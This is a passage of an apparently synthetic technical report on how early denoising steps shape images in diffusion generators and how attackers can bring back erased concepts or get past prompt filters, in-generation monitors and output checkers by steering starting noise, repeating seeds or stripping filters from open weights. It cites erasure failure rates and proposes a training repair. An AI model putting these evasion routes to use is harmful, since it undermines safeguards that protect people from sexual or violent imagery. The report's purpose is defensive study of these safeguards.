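# Early-Step Steering Attacks and Safety Filters in Image Diffusion Models

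## How diffusion image generators work and where safety checks act

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by removing noise. It starts with an array of random numbers and, over a few dozen steps, turns it into an image that fits a request, usually a line of text. The Stable Diffusion and FLUX families of image generators work this way. These models can also produce images their developers do not want, such as gore or sexual images of real people, so developers and hosting companies add safety checks around them.

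The first steps settle much of what the picture will show, so someone who interferes with them might be able to bypass the model's safety checks. In this report, early-step steering means changing the starting noise, an early intermediate state or the early conditioning (the prompt or reference image that guides generation) so that the later steps move towards a chosen result.

People use "safety filter" for at least five mechanisms, which differ in what, if anything, they examine. A prompt filter cannot detect an attack if the prompt is harmless and the signal is in the noise. A classifier that examines the finished image works the same way however the image was made. An edit to the model's weights does not examine anything. Researchers also group these mechanisms differently. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) counts guidance during sampling as an internal defence, along with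 weight editing. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) groups it with prompt filters and output checkers, because all of these stop working if someone deletes the code around the model. The second grouping is more useful for questions about attackers because it is based on what an attacker can remove.

### Noise, latents and the clean estimate

Developers train a diffusion model by spoiling real images and having the network work out what they added. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the spoiled image as

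x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original, ε is random Gaussian noise of the same size, and a_t is the share of signal left at noise level t. (It is a share of the variance, hence the square roots.) At a_t = 0.81 the mixture holds 0.9 times the picture and about 0.44 times the noise. At a_t = 0.01 it holds 0.1 times the picture and 0.995 times the noise, and a viewer would see static. Many texts, *Diffusion Models* (2025) among them, write ᾱ_t for the same quantity and define it as a running product: each small dose of noise keeps some fraction of the signal, and ᾱ_t multiplies those fractions together. The formula lets a trainer jump straight to any noise level without adding the doses one at a time.

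The network receives x_t and t, and training adjusts its weights until it predicts ε well. Rearranging the formula then gives the clean estimate, the finished image that the model predicts from a still noisy one:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise. Several safety checks depend on the clean estimate, which exists at every step, including the first, but the earliest estimates are blurry. Dividing by √a_t magnifies errors in the predicted noise. An error of 0.05 becomes about 0.5 in the clean estimate when a_t is 0.01, but only about 0.02 when a_t is 0.81.

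Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler (the routine that calls the network step by step) starts from pure noise, obtains a noise prediction, forms the clean estimate, and then mixes back slightly less noise than before. In the deterministic version that Song and colleagues introduced, one update is

x_(t−1) = √a_(t−1) · x̂_0 + √(1 − a_(t−1)) · ε̂

which is the forward formula again, with the model's guesses standing in for the true picture and the true noise. Other samplers also add a little fresh randomness at each step. Without it, and with the network, prompt and settings fixed, the starting noise alone determines the picture. Song and colleagues found that images grown from the same starting noise shared their high-level features even when the number of steps changed. The starting noise is therefore a control as well as a source of variety, which is why an attacker might care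 about it.

Many newer models follow a simpler, straight path between picture and noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, defines this path as z_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1. The network predicts a velocity v, the direction from picture to noise, instead of the noise. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) gives the corresponding estimate of the clean picture, z_t − t · v̂. This estimate no longer involves division, but it is still uncertain because the velocity depends on the unknown picture. Esser and colleagues point out that at the pure-noise end, the best prediction is the average of the training data.

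Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller array, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels in a single pass. Compressing each side by a factor of 8 reduces a 512-by-512 image to a 64-by-64 grid with a few numbers in each cell. The diffusion model denoises the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end. They did this to reduce computation, since most of the bits in an image describe detail that people hardly notice. Because there are no pixels during sampling, an ordinary image classifier can't check for unsafe content until the last step unless the operator uses extra computation to decode latents partway through.

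### Counting the steps

In papers on diffusion models, the timestep t measures noise. It counts down during generation, commonly from T = 1,000 towards 0, so early steps have high values of t. Song and colleagues showed that a model trained on all the timesteps can generate images using a much smaller subset, and 50 steps is a common choice.

When steps are counted forwards, step 1 is the noisiest. If the steps are evenly spaced, step s out of N corresponds to roughly t = (1 − s/N) · T. In Tan and colleagues' 50-step runs, for example, step 10 is t = 0.8T, and a person's identity is already visible in the clean estimate by that point. A finding about "timestep 800" of 1,000 therefore concerns the early part of the run, though the number looks late.

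"Early steps" means roughly the first fifth, or steps 1 to 10 of 50. On the straight-line path, a latent at t = 0.8 is still 0.8 times noise plus 0.2 times picture. The fraction is only a rough guide across models because different noise schedules leave different amounts of signal after the same number of steps. In a model that needs only four steps, the first fifth is less than one update.

### How the prompt enters the picture

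A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for its meaning, and the network receives these along with the noisy latent. On its own this gives a rather loose match between text and image. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to tighten it. During training they replaced the conditioning with an empty token at random, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. At each sampling step they ran the network both ways and combined the results:

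ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(prompt) − w · ε(no prompt)

Many later papers write the same formula as ε(no prompt) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)], with s = 1 + w. Qi and colleagues give 7.5 as the typical value of s for Stable Diffusion. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 at one position in the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with it. Guidance multiplies the difference of 0.10 by 7.5, so the sampler uses 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95, which is far above both predictions. The other form gives the same value, 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.20 = 0.95.

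Guidance trades variety for quality, as Ho and Salimans intended. It also amplifies small changes in the conditioning, making their effect on the update several times larger from step 1 onwards. The difference between the runs with and without the prompt isolates the prompt's contribution, so a safety monitor can read it with almost no extra computation. Some models use only one run. Black Forest Labs, for example, trained its open model FLUX.2 [dev] with guidance distillation, in which the model learns to reproduce the guided result in a single run. A monitor that subtracts one run from the other would presumably need the second run restored.

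Older and newer models combine text and image information differently. The latent diffusion models of Rombach and colleagues use cross-attention. The network computes a query from each image position and keys and values from the text embeddings, then gives each position a weighted mixture of the values. This updates the image representation but leaves the text embeddings unchanged. Stable Diffusion 3 instead uses joint attention, which places text and image tokens in one sequence and lets every token attend to every other, so the network's representation of the text also changes during image generation. *TIDE* (2026), a paper on high-resolution generation, reports that most of the leading models now use joint attention, while earlier diffusion transformers mainly used cross-attention.

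The shift from cross-attention to joint attention matters for safety because cross-attention gave defenders a separate channel to block. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that defences built on that channel carry over poorly to models with joint attention, which can also process a reference image in the same sequence as the prompt. They measured attention in two FLUX.1 models. In text-to-image generation, the flow from text to image was strongest within the first three sampling steps, after which the image tokens attended mostly to one another. In image editing, the flow from the reference image dominated most of the run. These results are averages over ten prompts, and attention scores do not prove that a particular flow caused the result. Still, they suggest that a prompt influences the image mostly in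 the early steps, while a reference image continues to influence it long afterwards.

### One request and the five checks

Suppose someone types "a lighthouse at dusk" into a hosted generator. A prompt filter checks the words. The text encoder turns them into embeddings, and a random number generator, started from a number called the seed, fills a latent with noise. The network, whose weights the developer may have edited to remove certain concepts, denoises the latent over 50 steps. Safety guidance may adjust each update, and a monitor may inspect the network's internal state at a few of the steps. The decoder turns the final latent into pixels, and a final-image checker examines them before the user sees the image. A given service may run only some of these checks.

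| Check | When it acts | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Before step 1 | The request, or the embeddings of its text | Whether generation starts; in some designs, the embeddings |
| Concept erasure | Before release, with effects at every step | Nothing about the individual request | The weights, and through them the model's predictions |
| Safety guidance | During sampling | The current latent or clean estimate, plus a description of unwanted content | The direction of the next update |
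| In-generation monitor | At chosen steps, often early ones | Predicted noise, internal features or the clean estimate | Whether generation continues |
| Final-image checker | After decoding | The finished pixels | Whether the user receives the image |

Some prompt filters classify the words of a prompt, and others work on its embeddings, where a disguised request may more closely resemble the content it disguises. SafeGuider scores the embedding of the token that marks the end of the prompt. If it finds a problem, it alters the embeddings so that the user gets a harmless version of the image instead of a refusal. None of these filters checks the noise. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that screening before sampling cannot track how the image develops.

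Unlike the other safety checks, concept erasure makes no decisions, so it cannot detect a suspicious request. It changes the model itself. *OPSD-Erase* describes two main methods. Developers can fine-tune the network, usually its attention layers or a small add-on, or they can compute new attention weights directly from a formula. Either way, every copy of the edited model includes the change. The edit protects only against inputs it generalises to, so one that works for ordinary prompts and ordinary random noise might not work for noise that somebody has chosen.

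Safety guidance and in-generation monitors both act partway through generation, and the literature does not always distinguish them clearly. *FlowGuard* (2026) lists SAFREE as an example of in-generation detection, while *OPSD-Erase* lists it under guidance. Guidance pushes the image away from unwanted content and lets generation finish. A monitor, as *FlowGuard* defines it, feeds an internal signal to a small classifier at a given step and ends generation if the result is positive.

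Monitors differ mainly in the signal they use. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) uses the predicted noise. The *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) uses features from inside the U-Net, the main convolutional network in older Stable Diffusion models. FlowGuard converts the latent into a rough picture with a linear decoder that takes little compute, and *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small probe to score the clean estimate without decoding it. Li and colleagues' detector measures the difference between the prompted and unprompted runs at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, then decides once, after step 15. Stopping a flagged request there saves the computing time of the remaining 35 steps, but the detector cannot catch anything that enters the latent later.

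The final-image checker examines the image the user would see, regardless of whether its content came from the prompt, the noise or an uploaded photograph. Qi and colleagues describe the one for Stable Diffusion, which replaces a flagged image with a black one. Wherever such a checker runs, early-step steering must both bring back forbidden content and produce an image that the checker misses.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how one commercial system stacks these layers. Language-model checks can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. A second model then examines all text and image inputs, and it also examines the output before the user sees it. OpenAI does not say in the card whether the generator is a diffusion model, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6. On test prompts written to break the rules, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst,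 one of the two models the card covers, produced a safe image 77.0% of the time. The system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe image that the safeguards would have let through. For sexual content, the corresponding figures were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. The figures combine blocks made before and after generation, and they measure resistance to difficult requests, not to tampering with the noise.

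### Who can steer the early steps

An attacker needs some way to influence the early steps, and users' access differs so much that a success rate means little unless we know what access the attack required.

Someone who runs open weights on their own computer has white-box access. They can set the starting noise to any values, rewrite the latent after any step, swap the conditioning partway through and ignore most of the checks. *OPSD-Erase* notes that once the code and weights are public, anyone can remove the safety pipeline and run the bare sampler. According to the Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* model card, the download includes input and output filters, and the licence requires users to run them or review images by hand. (Black Forest Labs now lists FLUX 3 as its current line.) The company says it may contact known deployers at random to verify this, but these contractual terms do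 not stop a private user from deleting the few lines of code that run the filters. The safety training stays in the weights after the filters are removed. Black Forest Labs applied it in several rounds against both text prompts and uploaded images, but a user with white-box access can try to undo it by retraining the model. For these users, it is more useful to test whether concept erasure survives a chosen starting noise, since evading a final-image checker that they could switch off proves very little.

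A user of a hosted image-to-image service has much less freedom and cannot change the latent between steps, but can still influence generation through the uploaded picture. Some tools encode the picture, add noise to it with the forward formula and begin denoising partway along, so the upload becomes part of the starting latent. Others, including FLUX.1 Kontext, supply the picture as extra tokens that the network attends to throughout. Either way, the user controls a rich signal that is present from the first step the service runs, and a filter that checks only text will miss it. Yang and colleagues report that erasure methods centred on text also leave this route open, because an unsafe reference image brings the visual content with it. The service can screen uploads, as OpenAI and Black Forest Labs do, and it still controls the final check.

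Some interfaces let users set the seed, which gives them limited control over the starting noise. A seed selects one of the random latents that the generator can produce, but it does not let users write a pattern into the latent, which has thousands of independent values. Users can try many seeds with the same prompt and keep the results they like. The prompt filter receives identical text each time, so only checks later in the process could distinguish the attempts.

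A user with prompt-only access can only send requests and receive results. The service draws new noise for each request, so repeating a prompt gives different images, but the user cannot reuse the starting noise behind a promising one. The prompt influences the early steps, and guidance amplifies its effect there. In the usual set-up, however, the prompt stays the same at every step, so the user cannot change it at step 5 and restore it at step 6. A prompt worded to get past a filter is therefore an ordinary prompt attack, even if it takes effect in the early steps.

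## Why the first denoising steps fix much of the picture

Someone who controls the first few latents can steer a picture only if those steps settle something that the later steps do not change. From 2020 onwards, researchers noticed that features such as the type of object or the background colour emerge in short stretches of the run. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) named these stretches and proved that they exist for a broad family of data. A critical window is the part of sampling in which one feature is settled. For example, the latent could become either a cat or a dog before the window, but almost every way of finishing the run after it gives a cat.

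### The forward-reverse experiment

One way to find the window in which a feature settles is to add noise to a finished image, up to a chosen level, with the forward formula and then denoise it. If the image shows a brown cat, a little noise changes only fine detail. With more noise, the cat may come back grey, and with a great deal there may be no cat at all. Generation passes through the same levels in the opposite order, from most to least noise, so a feature settles at roughly the level where it stops surviving this process.

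An older variant, which Li and Chen credit to Georgiev and colleagues, saves a latent partway through a run and restarts from there. With a deterministic sampler, this gives the same image every time. The forward-reverse experiment draws fresh noise on each trial, so it works with deterministic samplers too. Some image-to-image tools add noise to an uploaded picture and then denoise it in the same way, so the experiment also predicts which features of an upload will survive at a given noise setting.

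Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, turned the experiment into a general theorem. They treat everything a model can produce as a mixture of groups, each with its own share of the output. Choose a small group, S_init (brown cats), inside a larger one, S_target (all cats), and call everything else the rest. The theorem measures how far apart two distributions are by their total variation distance, TV, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. As usual, t measures noise, so a large t is early in the run. Two noise levels matter, for some small error ε:

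T_start = the largest t at which TV(noised S_target, noised rest) ≥ 1 − ε²

T_end = the smallest t at which TV(noised S_init, noised S_target) ≤ ε

Up to T_start, noised cats still look different from noised versions of everything else. From T_end upwards, noised brown cats look like noised cats of any colour. If t lies between T_end and T_start, then

TV(images the experiment returns, S_target) ≤ ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

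where W is the share of the rest divided by the share of S_target. In words, if you start from brown cats and add an amount of noise in that range, you get back ordinary cats in their usual mixture of colours. With less noise, the experiment returns only brown cats. The window for colour lies between those two regimes.

The proof has two steps. First, at noise level t, the distributions of noised brown cats and noised cats in general differ by at most ε, and running the same denoiser on both cannot increase the difference. Second, using a denoiser for every kind of image the model can make, instead of the ideal one for cats only, adds an error of at most ε · max(1, W)/√2, because noised cats hardly overlap with noised non-cats.

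With ε = 0.05 and cats making up half the output, W is 1 and the bound is about 0.085. If cats are a tenth of the output, W is 9 and the bound rises to 0.37. If they are one image in a hundred, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. A smaller ε would bring it back below 1 but narrow the range of noise levels. The images that a safety team worries about are often rare under ordinary prompts, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest for them.

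The theorem requires only that each noisier version of an image depend solely on the version before it and that the noising work the same way for every group. The data distribution can have any shape. Li and Chen's 2024 version required the data to be a mixture of strongly log-concave densities (single smooth peaks that fall away quickly on all sides), and its error grew with the number of dimensions. The newer proof has neither limitation and uses nothing specific to Gaussian noise, so it also applies to language models, where it offers an explanation for some jailbreaks.

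The theorem may not apply to a commercial generator, for two reasons. T_end can be larger than T_start, in which case no noise level qualifies. The theorem also assumes that the sampler exactly reverses the noising process for whatever distribution the model has learned. Real runs use a few dozen coarse steps, and classifier-free guidance pushes each update away from the exact reversal.

### An example with two classes

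Suppose a model can produce only two images, equally often, at the points +m and −m in latent space, where m has length 10. A noisy latent is x_t = √a_t · (±m) + √(1 − a_t) · ε, with ε now the Gaussian noise again. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that it will end at +m:

log-odds = 2 √a_t (m · x_t) / (1 − a_t)

If the true class is +m, m · x_t has mean √a_t · |m|², so the expected log-odds are 2 a_t |m|² / (1 − a_t).

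| a_t | Weight of picture and of noise | Expected log-odds for the true class | How often the likelier class is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 and 1.00 | 0.2 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 and 0.995 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 and 0.95 | 22 | 99.96% |

Log-odds of 22 are odds of billions to one, yet at a_t = 0.1 a viewer would see almost nothing but static. In a latent of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers each, the noise would have a length of about 121 and the picture's contribution a length of about 3. The class is still settled because only the noise along the line between the two images can confuse them. The rest of the noise is spread over thousands of other directions and doesn't affect the choice.

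If a newer model follows its straight-line path in evenly spaced steps, the three rows of the table correspond to points about 3%, 9% and 25% of the way through the run. By step 10 of 50, the expected log-odds are already 12.5.

The timing depends on the length of m. For two Gaussian clusters of unit width, Li, Karan and Chen place the centre of the window where a_t is about 1/|m|², which is 0.01 here, and the window does not widen as the number of dimensions grows. If m had length 1, the expected log-odds would not reach 2 until a_t = 0.5, halfway through an evenly spaced run. So the early steps fix features that move the latent a long way, while a small difference between two pictures can remain undecided much longer. Li and Chen extend the idea to a tree of nested groups, in which the sampler settles the broad group first and then the narrower ones inside it.

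### When features settle in real models

The theory does not give the timing for a real generator, but several groups measured it in 2025 and 2026, and all found that layout forms early. Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, decoded the model's estimate of the clean image at every step and scored its match to the prompt. The score rose steeply and then levelled off, with the sharpest bend 11% of the way through the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2 [dev]. By then the decoded estimates showed the main layout. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) puts this point slightly later, at 20 to 30% of the run, based on pictures of the network's internal features in Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5.

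Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, reached a similar figure while studying gender bias. They generated men and women in 20 occupations from the same starting noise, changing only the gender word in the prompt. The difference in layout between the two images reached about 80% of its final size within the first 10 to 20% of the steps. They then tried a remedy: follow the average of the "man" and "woman" predictions at first, and the user's actual prompt after that. Their overall measure of differences in posture, activity and framing fell by 79 to 97%. Differences in clothing and expression fell by only 13 to 28%, which suggests that those form later. (The averaging lasted for 6 of 28 steps in FLUX.1 but 20 of 50 in Stable Diffusion 2.0, so in some models it went well beyond the first fifth.)

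In the attention measurements by Yang and colleagues, described earlier, the flow from text to image peaked within the first three sampling steps, which suggests why a prompt acts so early. Three steps are about a tenth of the run if the measured runs had 28 steps, like those in the group's speed test. The flow was concentrated in the later blocks of the network, where text and image tokens share the same weights. The group saw the same pattern in FLUX.1 [schnell], a version that needs only a few steps. In editing, the reference image kept its influence for most of the run, and the written instruction had much less weight. Yang and colleagues averaged these measurements over only ten prompts, which is thin support for the safety regulator they built on them.

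Two other studies also found that the text matters less as the run goes on. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces how internal features affect one another in the four-step FLUX.1 [schnell]. In one example, with a prompt for a watercolour of a cat, suppressing the watercolour feature on the text side during the first two steps removed the style, while suppressing it during the last two left the image looking the same as the original. Although this example covers only one prompt, it comes from intervening on the model rather than from reading attention scores.

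The second study comes from Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They found that the contribution of text tokens to the attributes they tested fell at later steps of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their main experiment trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the generator's internal activations at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. At step 6 the latent was still 0.91 times noise and 0.09 times picture, close to the middle row of the two-class table. (This model's schedule spends many of its steps at high noise, so a fifth of the steps removes much less than a fifth of the noise.)

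Even so, the reader correctly answered 66.6% of questions about details the prompt had left open. It scored 35.9% without the activations, when it had to guess from the question alone, and a vision model given the decoded clean estimate scored 43.5%. Object placement, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, while clothing, hair, texture and colour became much more readable later. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a low score proves little, since the information might be present in a form their reader could not extract.

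Studies appear to disagree about when gender is settled. *LightFair* (2025) shows a Stable Diffusion run for "doctor" in which gender is almost indistinguishable 30% of the way through, and concludes that attributes form late. Chakraborty and colleagues found that gender became recognisable in the first 10 to 20% of steps in every model except PixArt-Σ. Different models and prompts could account for some of this. The disagreement may also arise because a feature can be present in the network's internal state before anyone can see it in a decoded picture, so gender may already be settled when the picture doesn't yet show it.

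### From "settled early" to "attackable early"

Most of these measurements come from runs that nobody disturbed. They suggest that early interference could be powerful, but they don't establish that an attacker must act early or that an early change will last.

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on five models. They began each image with a neutral prompt, such as a photo of a person, and partway through switched to a prompt with one added concept, such as an old person. They then used a vision-language model to judge whether the concept appeared in the result. They repeated this for about 800 descriptions, switching at different points in the run, and used 100 seeds, excluding those that produced the concept from the neutral prompt alone.

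Style, weather, season, time of day and colour became fixed first. Age and gender followed in the middle of the run. Of the human attributes, accessories could generally still be changed the latest. The table gives the figures for accessories as the share of the run completed at the switch.

| Model | Latest switch that worked 70% of the time | Latest switch that worked half the time |
|---|---|---|
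| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 47% | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 47% |

Every entry is well past the first fifth of the run. One of the monitors described earlier makes its only decision after step 15 of 50, which would come before any of these points. Other physical traits closed sooner in Stable Diffusion 3.5, with the half-success point at 31% of the run. In general, the models trained on a straight-line path (Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 [dev]) closed earlier and more abruptly than the older diffusion models.

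The result for colour seems to conflict with that of Yamamoto and colleagues, who found colour hard to read early on. Both may be right, because the two studies measured when a feature settles in different ways, and these measures need not agree. Sammani and colleagues measured how late one can still add a colour by naming it in the prompt, while Yamamoto and colleagues measured how early one can read a colour that the prompt never mentioned.

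The surrounding scene also affects how late a concept can be added. Sammani and colleagues could add a baby later in denoising to a playground than to a bus stop, and hospital scrubs later in a hospital than in a street. Concepts that clashed with the scene had to be added earlier. If this carries over to unsafe content, an attacker who uses a harmless prompt as cover would have fewer steps in which to introduce something that the prompt makes unlikely.

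They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with the concept and switching to the neutral prompt. Removal stopped working considerably earlier in the run than insertion did. They regard this measure as less stable, partly because it varied a lot between concepts. If the result holds, safety guidance would have only a short time to remove planted content after it appeared.

Chakraborty and colleagues switched prompts during denoising, specifying one gender for the first steps and the other for the rest. The gender requested for the later steps appeared in only 50 to 81% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. In the other 19 to 50%, the effect of the early prompt persisted despite the change. An attacker who controlled only the first steps would therefore often fail, and one who could also control later steps would do better.

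*Semantic-First* (Wang, 2026) provides weaker evidence on mood. It used reinforcement learning to make FLUX.1 [dev] match a target emotion, adding random variation during training either to the first four of 25 steps or to steps 21 to 24. In a pilot, moving the variation from early to late steps raised a measure of content stability across moods by 41.7%, but it also increased the two mood errors by 32.5% and 25.4%. In the full experiments, training with late variation still controlled mood better than no reinforcement learning, which suggests that late steps can change mood somewhat without changing the scene. This evidence is indirect because the retrained weights act at every step after training.

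None of these experiments tried to get past a safety check, so they show when interference affects a model's output but not whether a filter would detect it. Switching prompts mid-run also requires white-box access.

In the two-class example, odds of billions to one describe the effect of ordinary random noise, not resistance to an attacker. With a deterministic sampler, the final class depends only on which side of the midpoint between +m and −m the latent lies. Moving it across takes a shift of about 0.8 on average in the starting noise, about 3.2 at a_t = 0.1, and 10 when the image is finished. A deliberate change therefore requires a larger shift as the run proceeds, but remains possible. A real model has no single known line between safe and unsafe images, so these distances illustrate the trend and do not estimate the difficulty of an attack.

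An attacker who controls only the starting noise has less influence if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. An ordinary latent at a_t = 0.001 then leaves the class almost undecided, with log-odds of about 0.2. To raise the log-odds to 5, the attacker would have to place the latent about eight standard deviations along m, far outside the range of ordinary noise. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise fixes the outcome, and a much smaller change is enough.

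## How the starting noise can bring back an erased concept

Anyone who runs an edited model on their own hardware can choose the starting noise, so concept erasure is reliable only if it works for every starting noise. Developers cannot train on all of them because a starting latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 values, and training covers only a tiny sample of their possible combinations.

Researchers have brought erased concepts back with three kinds of starting noise: random noise that happens to produce the concept, noise recovered from an existing picture, and noise optimised until the concept appears. Anyone who repeats a prompt can get the first kind by chance, but using the other two requires setting the latent directly.

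### How developers train an erasure

*Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) presents ESD (Erasing Stable Diffusion) as a representative method. Developers freeze the original model and train a copy of it. Given a noisy latent, the original predicts the noise with and without a prompt that names the concept. The copy then learns to predict

ε(no prompt) − η · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

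where η sets the strength of the erasure. This is classifier-free guidance with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, the original model predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. If η is 1, the copy learns to predict 0.10 for the same prompt. If its unprompted prediction stays at 0.20, guidance at the usual 7.5 gives 0.20 − 0.75 = −0.55, which leads well away from the concept.

Two other methods change the weights differently. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) computes new cross-attention weights from a formula instead of training them. Receler trains a small add-on, partly on hostile prompts. All three methods work mainly on the link between a concept's name and its picture, so they may protect less well when an attacker leaves the name out.

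Methods with a training loop usually learn from pictures that the model makes itself, because developers have no ready set of images to unlearn. For each update, the training program picks a prompt that names the concept, draws a random starting latent and generates a picture with the current weights. It adds fresh noise to that picture at a random level t, then adjusts the weights to reduce an erasure loss. Over many updates, this minimises

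J(θ) = average over c, x_T and t of loss(θ; x_t, c)

where θ stands for the weights, c for the prompt, x_T for the starting noise and x_t for the picture after the program has added noise to it. The starting noise comes from the same Gaussian distribution as in normal use.

This sampling becomes less efficient as the erasure progresses. If a partly edited model still draws the concept from 5% of starting latents and each update uses four pictures, there is an 81% chance that none of them shows the concept. Such an update does little to fix the remaining failures. Developers cannot simply train for longer, because every update risks damaging unrelated content.

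In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) attribute the regions of noise where an erased concept survives to this combination. They illustrate the regions with a map of 4,000 latents, but a two-dimensional map can show little about a space with 16,384 dimensions. Their better evidence is that choosing the training noise differently removes many of the failures.

Some developers also restrict which steps they train on. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) updates the weights using only intermediate steps. The edited weights still act at every step, but the erasure training includes no examples from the noisiest ones.

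### Unlucky noise

Komaei Koma and colleagues took 200 prompts from the nudity section of a public benchmark and ran them on edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the benchmark's seed first, then 20 random seeds per prompt, which gave 4,000 images for each method. An image counted as a failure if the classifier Open-NSFW2 scored it above 0.5.

They then looked only at prompts that had passed with the benchmark seed. For these apparently safe prompts, changing just the seed brought the concept back in up to 55% of generations. They call this "probabilistic forgetting". The last column of the table covers a repair they tried on four of the methods.

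| Method | Failures with one seed (of 200) | Failures with 20 seeds (of 4,000) | Failure rate for prompts that first passed | Failures with 20 seeds after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 169 | 3,408 | 70% | – |
| Forget-Me-Not | 152 | 3,245 | 55% | – |
| UCE | 71 | 1,339 | 25% | – |
| EAP | 65 | 1,142 | 25% | 638 |
| MACE | 61 | 1,235 | 22% | – |
| Receler | 39 | 693 | 12% | 326 |
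| ESD | 28 | 510 | 7% | 201 |
| ACE | 28 | 491 | 4% | 60 |
| SalUn | 4 | 88 | 1% | – |

The 55% rate is for Forget-Me-Not, which barely erased the concept. It had 3,245 failures, compared with 3,408 for the unedited model. Only about 48 of its prompts had passed with the benchmark seed, so the rate also comes from a small sample. For the other erasure methods, the rate was between 1% and 25%. SalUn did best but had the worst image quality of the methods in the table. SAFREE, which guides sampling without changing the weights, had a rate of 31%.

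A one-seed test estimates a model's overall failure rate fairly well. ESD failed 28 of 200 times (14.0%) in the one-seed test and 510 of 4,000 times (12.75%) in the larger test. But a one-seed test doesn't reliably show which prompts are safe.

Imagine two edited models that both fail 14% of the time. In model A, 14% of prompts fail with every seed and the others never fail. In model B, every prompt fails with 14% of seeds. A one-seed test would give the two models about the same score, although 86% of prompts are safe in A and none are safe in B. Someone who ran any prompt with 20 random seeds in model B would have a 95% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.86²⁰).

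By the same calculation, a prompt that produces 20 safe images in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% would take about 300 safe images in a row from that prompt.

ESD lies between the two imaginary models. Its apparently safe prompts failed 7% of the time, which implies that the 28 prompts that failed with the benchmark seed failed again about half the time.

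The measured rate also depends on who or what judges the images, so the ranking of methods is more reliable than any single rate. A second classifier, NudeNet, flagged 212 of the 4,000 ESD images (5.3%), fewer than half as many as Open-NSFW2. Human annotators reviewed 2,000 ESD images from 100 prompts and found nudity in 480 (24%).

A user doesn't need to control the noise to bring back an erased concept. Someone with prompt-only access can repeat the request and will usually get new noise. Repeated requests expose a weakness in the erasure without any steering, though a final-image checker could still block the result.

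#### Training on the noise that still fails

Adaptive noise sampling is the repair that Komaei Koma and colleagues propose. For each update, the training program draws 20 random latents, generates a picture from each, and has a classifier score every picture from 0 to 1 for the concept. It then trains on the four with the highest scores, giving each the weight

w_i = A_i / (Ā + γ)

where A_i is the picture's score, Ā is the average over all 20, and γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four pictures score 0.9 and sixteen score 0.05, the average is 0.22. The four get a weight of about 4.1 each, and the program discards the sixteen that are already nearly clean.

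With this change, the failures in the 4,000-image test fell by 44% for EAP and 88% for ACE, with ESD and Receler in between. Among prompts that had passed with the benchmark seed, the failure rate fell from 7% to 2% for ESD and from 25% to 10% for EAP. The repaired models also resisted hostile prompts better. The success rate of one white-box prompt attack against ESD fell from 76% to 23%.

The gains were smaller for newer generators. With erasure methods built for those models, failures fell from 1,245 to 938 in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 1,002 to 703 in FLUX.1 [dev]. The repaired FLUX model still failed in 18% of images, compared with 39% for the original.

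Generating 20 pictures for every update lengthened ACE training from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, which is tolerable for an edit that a developer makes once. UCE has no training loop, so it cannot use the repair. The repair is also not guaranteed to work for very rare latents, which might never appear in the training or test samples.

### Noise recovered from an existing picture

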